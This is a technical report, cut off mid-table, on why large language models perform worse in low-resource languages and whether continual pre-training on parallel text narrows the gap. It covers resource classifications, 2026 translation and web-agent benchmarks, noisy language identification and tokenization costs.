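# Performance gaps of large language models in low-resource languages, and whether continual pre-training on parallel data narrows them

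## Languages, language models and parallel text: the terms needed

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models run chatbots, translate documents and answer questions, and they do this far better in English and a few dozen other languages than in the rest of the world's 7,000 or so. Much of this gap exists because developers train the models mostly on web text, which includes a great deal of English and very little Twi or Tigrinya. The gap persists in recent models. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked five leading systems for long pieces of writing in 141 languages. All five kept to the requested language where resources were richest, and clear differences between them appeared where resources were poorest.

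One common remedy is to continue training a finished model on text in the languages it handles badly. Some research teams use ordinary text for this, while others add parallel text, which consists of sentences paired with their translations.

### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by giving every candidate a probability. In their example, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, a program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

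Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words stay whole because English dominates the training text. Words in other languages break into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title, including three for "Trägheit" (inertia).

Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was. That measure, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the sentence above continues with "all", the loss at that point is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. Only a model that gave the true token a probability of 1 would score zero. Over a text of N tokens the loss is the average:

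L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) slightly in the direction that lowers L. The text needs no labelling because it already contains the tokens the model must predict. L is averaged over tokens, not languages, so a language that contributes one token in ten thousand has about one ten-thousandth of the weight.

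Pre-training is this procedure applied to a vast body of text. Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained specifically to follow requests. Developers then use instruction tuning to train the base model to follow requests, using questions and commands paired with suitable responses.

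Researchers can still test a base model by few-shot prompting. They put a few solved examples before the real question and take the model's most probable continuation as its answer. For example, a prompt might contain three news headlines, each followed by its topic, then a fourth with the topic left blank. The model's parameters do not change. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the examples seem mainly to convey the task and the form of the answer, and even examples with wrong answers can raise a score. A few-shot score therefore partly reflects how well the model picks up a format.

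### Continual pre-training

Continual pre-training (CPT) starts from a base model and resumes next-token training on a large amount of new text, before any instruction tuning. Training from scratch uses the same loss but starts from random parameters, so the developers choose the full mix of languages and pay for all the training. Fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, also starts from an existing model but usually uses a much smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task or style of behaviour.

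The amount of text used in continual pre-training (CPT) varies greatly. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data*, continued the training of two 8-billion-parameter Llama models for 419 billion tokens without parallel text and for 671 billion with it, roughly 3% and 4.5% of the 15 trillion tokens used in the models' original pre-training. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining*, used only about 100 million tokens of natural-language text for each group of languages, several thousand times less. Both teams call the procedure CPT, but there is no strong reason to expect the same side effects from such different amounts of text.

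The best-known side effect is catastrophic forgetting. New training changes the same parameters that carry the old abilities, so a model can get better at Khmer and worse at French. The usual way to limit this is replay, which mixes some of the original kind of data into the new text. Ji and colleagues added scientific papers, books and programming code to their mixes, partly to preserve the base models' abilities. They also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, to 0.0001, because the 0.0003 used in Llama 3's original training made the loss fluctuate and gave poor results.

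A more welcome effect is cross-lingual transfer, in which training a model on one language improves its performance in another. Li and colleagues tested for this by, for example, training a model on Zulu and then testing it on Xhosa and Swati, two close relatives that they had kept out of the new training text.

### Monolingual and parallel data

Monolingual data is text in one language at a time. A monolingual training mix may still span hundreds of languages; it lacks only the links between them. Parallel data supplies those links by setting a sentence beside another that means the same thing:

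- English: Water is life.
- Swahili: Maji ni uhai.

Researchers also call such data bilingual data or bitext. It is appealing for CPT because the model can use a sentence in one language to predict its translation in another. If a training sequence contains an English sentence, a label for Swahili, and then the Swahili translation, the model can lower its loss on "maji" (water) by connecting it to "water" in the English sentence. Without the English, it would have little reason to predict "maji" over thousands of other Swahili words. The hypothesis, which experiments have to test, is that training on millions of such pairs ties the weak language to knowledge the model already has in English.

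A model that has processed many sequences in which one language follows another may continue the pattern when it isn't wanted, which is called language mixing. Li and colleagues report that one model gave the Chinese translation they had asked for and then continued in Marathi. Language mixing can ruin a translation score even when the translation itself is good.

Parallel text also covers fewer languages than monolingual text. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) indexed the resources available for 8,168 languages and found that only 690 had any sentences in nine large parallel collections.

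### What counts as low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) reports that the English edition of Wikipedia, a standard source of training text, held 10.7 gigabytes, against 108 megabytes for Hausa, 8.6 megabytes for Twi and 1.1 megabytes for Tigrinya. English had about a hundred times as much text as Hausa and nearly ten thousand times as much as Tigrinya.

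Researchers do not agree on what counts as a low-resource language. Hämäläinen (2021), in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, complained that the field had never defined the term and applied it to almost anything except English. Massoud and Ahmadi later searched the titles and abstracts of some 80,000 papers on language processing and found the label applied to 1,073 languages, whose numbers of speakers range from a few hundred to more than a billion. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers and found several meanings in use, from a shortage of data to a shortage of native speakers or a lack of official standing. Among the papers that cited a shortage of data, the most common complaint was a lack of labelled examples, not of raw text. The distinction matters here because CPT uses raw text.

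*Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) prefers "low-resourced" to "low-resource", arguing that the shortage is a state a language can leave rather than an inherent property of the language.

The most widely used classification of languages comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted languages into six classes using the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which they used as a stand-in for raw text.

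| Class | Nickname | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Maltese, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Dutch, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
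| 5 | Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 1 languages have some raw text and almost no labelled data. Class 2 languages have a few labelled datasets. Class 4 languages have nearly as much raw text as class 5 but less labelled data. The scheme has no token threshold.

Researchers who train models tend to count tokens instead. For *EMMA-500*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered monolingual text in 939 languages and trained on the 546 that had more than 100,000 tokens each. They sort those languages into five tiers: high (over 1 billion tokens, 27 languages), medium-high (over 100 million, 79), medium (over 10 million, 68), medium-low (over 1 million, 162) and low (under 1 million, 210). For speed they count tokens by splitting at spaces, which badly undercounts Chinese because a whole clause without spaces counts as one token. The tiers also reflect how much text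 the team collected, not how much exists, so Maltese and Mongolian are in the top tier, above Spanish.

Ji and colleagues (2025) use a different scale for language pairs in parallel data. A pair they call "low" has more than 1 million tokens, whereas a "low" language has fewer than 1 million.

Li and colleagues sort languages into three tiers by their number of tokens in a single parallel collection, Lego-MT. High-resource languages have more than 1 billion tokens, medium-resource languages have 10 million to 1 billion, and low-resource languages have fewer than 10 million. The schemes classify the same languages very differently.

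| Language | Joshi and colleagues | Ji and colleagues, monolingual tiers | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | class 5 | high | high |
| Chinese | class 5 | medium | high |
| Spanish | class 5 | medium-high | not among the training languages |
| Maltese | class 2 | high | not among the training languages |
| Zulu | class 2 | medium-high | low |

Li and colleagues train on six languages that they class as low-resource: Zulu, Khmer, Kyrgyz, Chichewa, Shona and Wolof. Ji and colleagues place the first five in their medium-high tier and Wolof in their medium-low tier. The two groups' results for "low-resource languages" therefore mostly cover different languages, which may partly explain any disagreement between them.

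A continuous score avoids some of these problems. Massoud and Ahmadi rate each language from 0 to 100 on corpora, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and parallel data, and 73.6% of the 8,168 languages score below 10. Their ranking mostly preserves the order of Joshi's classes, but the classes account for only 61% of the variation in the score, and scores within class 0 range from 0 to 60. The score still depends on how data are labelled. Malay scores only 24, despite a population figure of about 250 million that covers the whole continuum of Malay varieties, because researchers file most of the relevant data under Indonesian. For machine translation, a language's presence in large text collections predicts results better than the combined score does, with a rank correlation of 0.49 against 0.37.

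### The gap, and how it can shrink

Take one test and two groups of languages. Let S_high be a model's average score in the high-resource group and S_low its average in the low-resource group. The score may be accuracy, or for translation a measure of overlap with a reference translation, such as BLEU (which compares words) or chrF++ (which compares mainly characters). The gap is

G = S_high − S_low

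Now put the model through CPT and mark the new scores with a prime. The amount by which the gap narrows is

G − G′ = (S′_low − S_low) + (S_high − S′_high)

The first bracket is the low group's gain and the second is the high group's loss. The formula adds them as if they were the same kind of thing, which causes a problem that an example with invented numbers illustrates.

| | S_high | S_low | G |
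|---|---|---|---|
| Before CPT | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Weak languages gain | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Strong languages lose | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Both groups lose | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Both groups gain | 90 | 50 | 40 |

Three of the four outcomes shrink the gap by the same 10 points, but only one of those three benefits any group. In the fourth, every group is better off and the gap does not change. A smaller G is therefore weak evidence that speakers of low-resource languages have a better model, and it has to be reported with both group scores.

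Group averages can hide losses as well. Suppose ten low-resource languages all score 40, and the new training text covers seven of them. If those seven rise to 52 and the other three fall to 32, the group average still rises from 40 to 46. The same can happen across tasks if a model gets better at translating into a language but worse at understanding questions in it.

The choice of cut-off also changes G, even without any training. If three languages score 80, 60 and 30, the gap is 70 − 30 = 40 when the middle one counts as high-resource, and 80 − 45 = 35 when it counts as low-resource. Zulu could be the middle language under the schemes above.

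If a model shows a smaller gap between languages after further training on parallel text, it may have improved in its weak languages, become worse in its strong ones, or fallen behind in other languages or tasks.

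## How large the differences between languages are in 2026

The best models of 2026 lose little meaning when translating between English and German but a good deal between English and Fijian. Several open-weight models lose nearly all the meaning in the Fijian translations. Four research groups measured such differences during the year, testing how well models translate, keep to a requested language, and carry out tasks on a website.

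### Translating out of English and back

Checking a translation into Fijian normally takes a Fijian speaker or an existing Fijian translation to compare it with. Round-trip translation needs neither, because a model translates an English sentence into Fijian and then back into English, and a judge compares the two English texts.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models this way between March and July 2026. The three researchers work for RWS, a language-services company. They used the same 100 English items for each of 29 target languages, choosing items whose meaning is easily lost, such as irony, idioms, and passages where the reader has to work out which of two women did what. Three small language models from different companies scored how much of the meaning survived from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to 0–1. The main results use only the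 50 items that four strong models handled worst, so ordinary sentences would score higher.

Averaged over all the models, Portuguese scored 0.89, German 0.88 and French 0.87, while Guarani scored 0.31, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. Burkert and colleagues found that languages with more text on the web tend to score higher, with a correlation of 0.86 between the score and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use as training text. German makes up about 6% of the pages and Fijian 0.0001%, a ratio of about 60,000. Fijian scores 0.59 lower than German, or roughly 0.12 lower for every tenfold drop in web text. The correlation is much the same among the ten Indo-European languages (0.86) and the other 19 (0.84), so kinship with English does not explain the pattern.

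Maltese is the clearest exception. Its share of Common Crawl is 0.003%, the same as Kinyarwanda's, yet it averages 0.74. With GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, Maltese scores 0.88 and Kinyarwanda 0.67. Burkert and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Maltese benefits from the curated parallel text and public investment that come with being an official language of the European Union. If so, parallel text can make up for missing web text, at least in translation. Alternatively, models may have seen more Maltese than expected from its share of Common Crawl, since Ji and colleagues collected enough monolingual Maltese to put it in their top tier.

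The low-resource group in M-GATE consists of Kyrgyz, Tagalog, Assamese, Maltese, Kinyarwanda, Tigrinya, Quechua, Guarani, Fijian and Dzongkha. The researchers grouped languages by web share and ratings of digital and institutional support rather than by a single cut-off. They placed Khmer in the middle group although it has less web text than Kyrgyz or Tagalog. Moving one or two borderline languages like Khmer to another group would change the group averages slightly.

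Round trips also have a known weakness, because a model could write poor Fijian that it can still translate back well, or write good Fijian and then mistranslate it. Three professional linguists marked 300 of the round trips, and their average marks correlated at 0.78 with those of the judge models, both overall and in the low-resource languages. The linguists gave marks about 0.3 points higher than the judges did in high-resource languages but no higher in low-resource ones, so the gap would be slightly larger by human marking. But the linguists, like the judges, saw only the English. The scores therefore reflect both translation steps together and give only indirect evidence about the text a Fijian reader would receive.

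### Longer chains

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) uses a harder version of the test, translating 200 texts from English through chains of four languages and back. One of its two low-resource chains runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the other through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. A judge model subtracts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a text passes if it keeps at least 80 points. The table gives the percentage of texts that passed.

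| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, with reasoning | 89.5 | 82.0 | 28.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.3 | 57.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.7 | 46.5 | 0.2 |

The first four models are within eight points of each other on the high-resource chains but spread over forty points on the low-resource ones. Part of that spread comes from the method, because errors accumulate along a chain and one language that a model handles badly can make a text fail regardless of the other three. Gemini 3 Flash passed 78.5% of texts on the African chain and 40.0% on the South American one, but these figures don't show whether Quechua or Guarani caused the lower pass rate.

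The pass mark also affects the results, because a single critical error deducts 25 points, which is enough to fail a text. When the same judge instead gave each text one overall mark from 0 to 100, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 79.4 on the low-resource chains and the runner-up 64.4, a lead of 15 points rather than 27. Gemini 3 Flash is well ahead on both measures, but a pass rate of one third sounds worse than an average mark in the sixties, even though the two describe much the same output.

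Skorobogat and colleagues argue that translation is a better test of language ability than the translated exams that developers often report. Across six models, scores on a multilingual mathematics test had a rank correlation of 0.94 with scores on English mathematics, but only −0.09 with user ratings of the same models on LMArena, a site where people compare answers. Their own round-trip translation scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the user ratings. Six models is a small sample, and because the ratings covered only Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, the check gives little assurance about Amharic or Quechua.

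### Languages a model lists and languages it can write

Developers of the leading models do not publish complete lists of supported languages, so a user may well ask the model which languages it supports. Mukherjee and colleagues asked five models this question in 20 English wordings. They then had each model write a sentence in every language it had listed, and checked the sentences with a language identification program.

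| Model | Languages in at least one of 20 lists | Languages in all 20 lists | Listed at least once and confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 28 | 134 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 38 | 140 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 1 | 134 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 7 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 9 | 17 |

Llama 4 Maverick's lists of the languages it could use ranged from one language to 183, depending on the wording of the question. Only English appeared in all of them. Models can also leave out languages they can handle. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not list Albanian, yet a preview version of the same model scored 0.89 on Albanian in M-GATE, level with its score for Portuguese. Llama 4 Maverick answered "no" when asked whether it could write or speak Welsh, then correctly translated a Welsh sentence into English.

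The researchers next tested the models on actual tasks in 203 languages: short stories, conversations with a language learner, translation, and programming problems described in the given language. In most prompts, they told the models to reply "unable to perform this task" if they could not do it, but the models rarely did. The models usually attempted more than 94% of tasks, and often more than 98%, but far fewer of the results were correct. GPT-5.4 produced valid Python for 99.4% of the programming problems, but only 76.0% of its programs passed the tests. It also had the best translation scores, but still averaged only 35 out of 100 on chrF++ when translating from English into the other languages.

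In the long pieces of writing, Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the requested language 87% of the time and GPT-5.4 74% across the 14 languages from Joshi and colleagues' class 0, the class with the least data. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B, scored 49% and 21%. The language identification program recognised only 90% of known samples from class 0, so some of the large models' apparent failures are probably identification errors. Such errors cannot account for Qwen 2.5 3B's score of 21%.

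### Carrying out tasks on websites

In *LOWAGENT*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) test whether a model that understands a language only roughly can still choose the right actions on a website. They built six working sites, including a shop, a railway ticket office and a government services portal, each in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. The five versions differ only in language, with the same code, records and correct answers. For each task, a model reads the page as text with numbered links and forms, and chooses one action at a time. The task counts as done only if the final answer or the site's database is right.

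The researchers call all four non-English languages low-resource without giving a cut-off. The label is loose for Hindi and Bengali, which Skorobogat and colleagues put in a medium-resource chain. The table gives the percentage of the 450 text tasks that each model completed.

| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4 | 82.7 | 84.9 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
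| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 68.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6 | 72.4 | 74.7 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2 | 49.8 | 53.8 | 49.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.9 | 43.1 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 24.9 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7 | 10.9 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Three models with nearly equal scores in English differ by up to 14 points in Urdu, so a developer could not have used an English test to choose between them. Gemma 3 4B has a small gap in every language only because it scores poorly in almost all of them. Llama 3.1 8B, which is of the size and family that Ji and colleagues trained further, scores less than a fifth as high in Amharic as in English.

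The team ran all eight models at their lowest reasoning setting, so they wrote out few or no intermediate steps before acting. Higher settings might have raised the scores. Monjur and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B by rewarding them for choosing the correct next action on 15 tasks per site, in all five languages. Both models improved by around 5% on the remaining tasks, with larger gains in the other four languages than in English.

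### What the differences cost users

In public services, the result of these gaps is a form filled in wrongly or not at all. The government portal in LOWAGENT offers services such as identity documents and passports. GPT-OSS-20B, a free model that an agency could run on its own computers, completes about 64 of 100 website tasks in English and about 31 in Amharic. Some failures are easy to mistake for successes. In one Bengali shopping task, an agent found the right kind of product but skipped the price filter and chose an item outside the buyer's price limit.

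In education, learners are badly placed to notice a model's mistakes. The models in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests mostly held the practice conversation in the language requested, but the researchers didn't check the grammar. Burkert and colleagues did test grammar, with 100 sentences per language that linguists wrote to trick models. Averaged over languages, the typical model did no better than chance at saying whether a sentence contained an error, and models caught only 44% of the errors. The same models did far better on ordinary errors. Each language has its own set of sentences, so these results can't be used to measure gaps between languages. The GPT-5 models are among the best at translation but score weakly on grammar, so a model that translates well may still proofread poorly.

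None of the four groups tested medical conversations, so any conclusion about health is an inference. Models most often lose unstated meaning in round-trip translation. In M-GATE, items that depend on implication or allusion averaged 0.62 and those that depend on hedging, irony or who did what averaged 0.63, compared with 0.79 for plain sentences. A doctor who says "probably" is hedging, and a care plan must make clear whether the patient or the nurse changes the dressing. Patients would also get little warning of a bad translation, because models seldom decline to translate.

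Languages also differ in how much they cost to use. Providers charge by the token, so the price of a text depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits it into tokens. Burkert and colleagues measured the number of tokens per character relative to English. European languages close to English need about 1.1 times as many. Khmer needs 2.2 times as many and Tigrinya 3.4 with Google's tokenizer, but both need 10 to 13 times as many with those of Mistral and NVIDIA. The same Khmer text can therefore cost about six times as much with one tokenizer as with another, even at equal prices per token. Comparisons across scripts are rougher, because a character carries more meaning in some scripts than in others.

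Models also tend to behave less safely in these languages than in English, as earlier studies that Mukherjee and colleagues review have found.

### Where the gap is narrowing

The models in M-GATE came out between May 2024 and June 2026. With each model at its best setting, the average score over that period rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource languages. The gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.34.

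This comparison covers different models at different dates, few of them from before 2025, so it does not follow any one model through further training. The gap also narrows almost automatically because languages already near the top of the scale have little room to rise. The rise in the low-resource scores depends on the choice of languages, though not on that ceiling. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled written standard, which left out Kurdish, for example. Thousands of smaller languages have less written text than any on their list.

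Individual models differ much more than the averages suggest. The next table gives each model's average score in the nine high-resource target languages and in the ten low-resource ones, along with its score in one language from each group.

| Model | High-resource average | Low-resource average | German | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
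| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

The gap for OpenAI's models fell by about two thirds between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, again because the weak languages improved. Some of that progress needs no new training text. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.5's low-resource average by 0.11 and its high-resource average by only 0.03. However, high reasoning also made GPT-5.5 write about 84 times as much output on the grammar sentences. Reasoning doesn't help every model. In Skorobogat and colleagues' low-resource chains, it raised GLM-5's pass rate from 1.0% to 18.8% but lowered Gemma 4 31B's from 32.0% to 27.2%.

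Progress is much weaker among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (the last four models in the table). The 2026 models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra all come within 0.02 of GPT-5.5 in German, but in Tigrinya they score between 0.03 and 0.56, while GPT-5.5 scores 0.77. Continual pre-training requires access to a model's parameters, so outside the large companies it usually starts from a model with a gap of this size.

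Newer models do not always have smaller gaps on websites either. GPT-6 Luna scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Luna in English and much lower in Urdu, where the score fell from 76.0% to 68.0%. The gap with English widened in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu and narrowed a little in Amharic. Two models from one company, both at their lowest reasoning setting, are limited evidence for a trend, but these results do not clearly show the steady narrowing seen in translation.

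## How scarce data turns into poor performance

Translation scores rise steeply with a language's share of web text, but this correlation does not explain how scarce text harms a model. The direct effect is that the model has fewer sentences to learn from. Small text collections also tend to be noisier, many small languages need far more tokens per sentence, and small languages share the model's parameters with much larger ones.

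### How much text there is

English accounts for about 41% of Common Crawl, according to the estimates that Burkert and colleagues used. German, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and French have between 4.6% and 6% each, Korean 0.8%, Thai 0.4% and Nepali 0.05%. Fijian and Dzongkha have 0.0001% each, so Common Crawl has roughly 400,000 English pages for every Fijian page. A language's number of speakers does not reliably predict its share. For example, Tagalog has about 80 million speakers, but much of the Philippine web is in English.

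*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) turned nearly 100 Common Crawl snapshots into a free training collection of 5 billion documents in languages other than English. It has 1,868 parts, each holding one language in one script. Only 203 contain at least 10,000 documents, and 642 contain 100 or fewer. Africa has over 2,000 languages, but the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the collection. Russian alone makes up 13%.

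Developers can train on a small language more often than its share of the data would suggest, commonly by raising each language's share to a power below 1 before sampling. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a power of 0.3, which would cut the ratio of German to Fijian from about 60,000 to about 27. But the amount of Fijian text stays the same, so the model would go through it about 2,200 times for every pass through the German text.

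Repetition soon stops helping. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs, convert repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text. If a language has U unique tokens and the model trains on D tokens of it, where D is larger than U, then

effective data = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

The constant λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If λ is 1, for example, the second pass is worth 63% of the first, ten passes together are worth just under two first passes, and further passes add almost nothing. Dag and colleagues used formulas fitted on small models to predict the loss of a larger one, which they trained on 200 languages for 68.7 billion tokens. The predictions were worst for languages whose text they had repeated many times in training, and a similar correction for repetition cut the typical error from 0.32 to 0.17.

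### How clean the text is

To collect text in one language, developers run a language identification program over the web and keep the pages that it labels with that language. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, show with simple arithmetic why this fails for rare languages. Suppose the program recognises 99% of the pages in a language and wrongly gives that label to only 0.01% of all other pages. If the web has 100 billion pages and 10,000 are in the language, the program finds 9,900 of them, along with 10 million pages in other languages. Fewer than one page in a thousand is correct. In general,

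share of correct pages = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

where x is the language's share of the web, r the proportion of its pages that the program finds, and f the proportion of other pages that it labels wrongly. For English, with x at 0.41, a program with the same error rates would collect text that is more than 99.9% English.

Caswell and colleagues at Google ran into this problem with their own language-identification programs, which scored above 90% on test sets covering up to 1,629 languages. When people checked the text collected from the web, only about 5% was in the right language for many of the smaller languages. Some languages had their own typical errors. Half of the supposed Oromo text consisted of English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because the letter sequences in "essay" are very common in Oromo. The program also labelled a stock notice about verified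 Instagram profiles as Balinese.

Languages are especially hard to separate from much larger relatives. Caswell and colleagues give the example of Nigerian Pidgin, which programs confuse with English. Some sentences are correct in two languages, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which *CHALIS* (2026) lists as both Czech and Slovak. Penedo and colleagues found that in roughly a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents in their corpora contained none of the language's characteristic words. Text from a larger relative sometimes made up over 90% of a corpus.

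Filtering the worst-affected corpora raised the share of correct text by almost 30% for some of the languages checked by hand. It also shrinks corpora that are already small. For Swahili, the best-performing model came from a setting that discarded almost 65% of the text labelled as Swahili.

Standard tests make language identification programs look better than they are. For *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues asked native speakers to label web text in 109 language varieties. GlotLID, the program behind FineWeb2, had an F1 score of 68.6 on this text, compared with 96.5 on professionally translated sentences. F1 combines how much of a language's text a program finds with how often its labels are right. The two tests cover different languages, which probably explains part of the drop.

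For many small languages, religious texts are the main material available for training the programs that find web text in a given language. A program trained on the Bible is better at finding Bible text than shop pages or forum posts. In 70% of the FineWeb2 corpora, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on such a corpus has little chance to learn everyday vocabulary. Some older collections were worse. *Quality at a Glance* (2021) reports a manual check of 205 corpora, at least 15 of which contained no usable text.

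Machine translation adds another kind of bad text. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) grouped 6.4 billion web sentences in 90 languages with their translations. On average, a translated sentence belonged to a group covering 8.6 languages in the ten languages with the least text, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Groups covering eight or more languages scored 68.3 on an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with 74.5 for groups of two, which suggests that machines produced most of the large groups. Many of the sentences came from low-quality advice articles in English.

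Thompson and colleagues conclude that a large part of all web text in smaller languages is machine translated. They measured quality only among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, so the conclusion for smaller languages is an inference. It also does not cover languages that no translation system supported. The pages date from 2017 to 2020, before chatbots made it easy to generate text. Where the conclusion holds, a model trained on these pages learns the mistakes of old translation systems, and the same sentences can end up in collections of parallel text.

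### How many tokens a sentence takes

Even clean text can take a lot of computation to train on. *OPENSEAL* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) counts the tokens in a collection of sentences in Southeast Asian languages and their English translations, using the tokenizer of OLMo 2, an English-only base model. The 10.0 million Burmese sentences come to 1.2 billion tokens, or 120 per sentence, while their English translations come to 0.2 billion, or 20 per sentence. The table gives the same calculation for other languages, along with the number of sentences that fit into 4,096 tokens, the most that OLMo 2 can process at once.

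| Language | Sentence pairs | Tokens per sentence | Tokens per English translation | Sentences in 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 10.0 million | 120 | 20 | 34 |
| Khmer | 5.8 million | 103 | 17 | 39 |
| Tamil | 42.5 million | 87 | 16 | 47 |
| Thai | 29.0 million | 55 | 21 | 74 |
| Vietnamese | 50.1 million | 48 | 26 | 85 |
| Indonesian | 70.5 million | 31 | 27 | 131 |

Because the published counts are rounded to the nearest 0.1 billion, the ratio for Burmese could be between about 4.6 and 8.3. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, and many of its words share pieces with words in other languages that use it. Burmese has its own script, and each character takes three bytes to store. A tokenizer with few Burmese entries has to split the text into very small pieces, sometimes single bytes.

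A Burmese user can therefore fit about a sixth as many sentences into this model's context window as an English user can. Each sentence also costs about six times as much and takes the model about six times as many steps to write. Liao, Herold and colleagues (2024) point out in *IKUN for WMT24 General MT Task* that long sequences use more GPU memory in training.

The model also learns less from each token. A training budget of 1 billion tokens covers about 50 million English sentences but only 8 million Burmese ones. Once the first few pieces of a Burmese word identify the word, the rest are easy to predict, so the model learns little about meaning from them. Token counts can therefore overstate how much text a language has. The Burmese and Malay sides of the collection each contain 1.2 billion tokens, but Malay has 56.8 million sentences and Burmese has only 10.0 million.

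Models also tend to represent a language worse when its words are split into more tokens. *LLaMAX* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely Llama 2's internal representation of a sentence matched that of its English translation, across 102 languages. The match got worse as the number of tokens per word rose, with a rank correlation of about −0.88. This does not show that splitting causes the poor match, because a language with little training text would have both problems anyway.

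### Adding tokens to the vocabulary

One remedy is to add whole words or longer word pieces to the tokenizer before continuing to train. Each new token needs an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Developers usually set this to an average of existing embeddings and rely on training to improve it.

Lu and colleagues added different numbers of tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary and trained the model on 10,000 English-Romanian or English-Bengali sentence pairs. They then scored its translations from English with spBLEU, a form of BLEU that uses the same tokenizer for every language.

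| New tokens | Tokens per Romanian word | Romanian score | Tokens per Bengali word | Bengali score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
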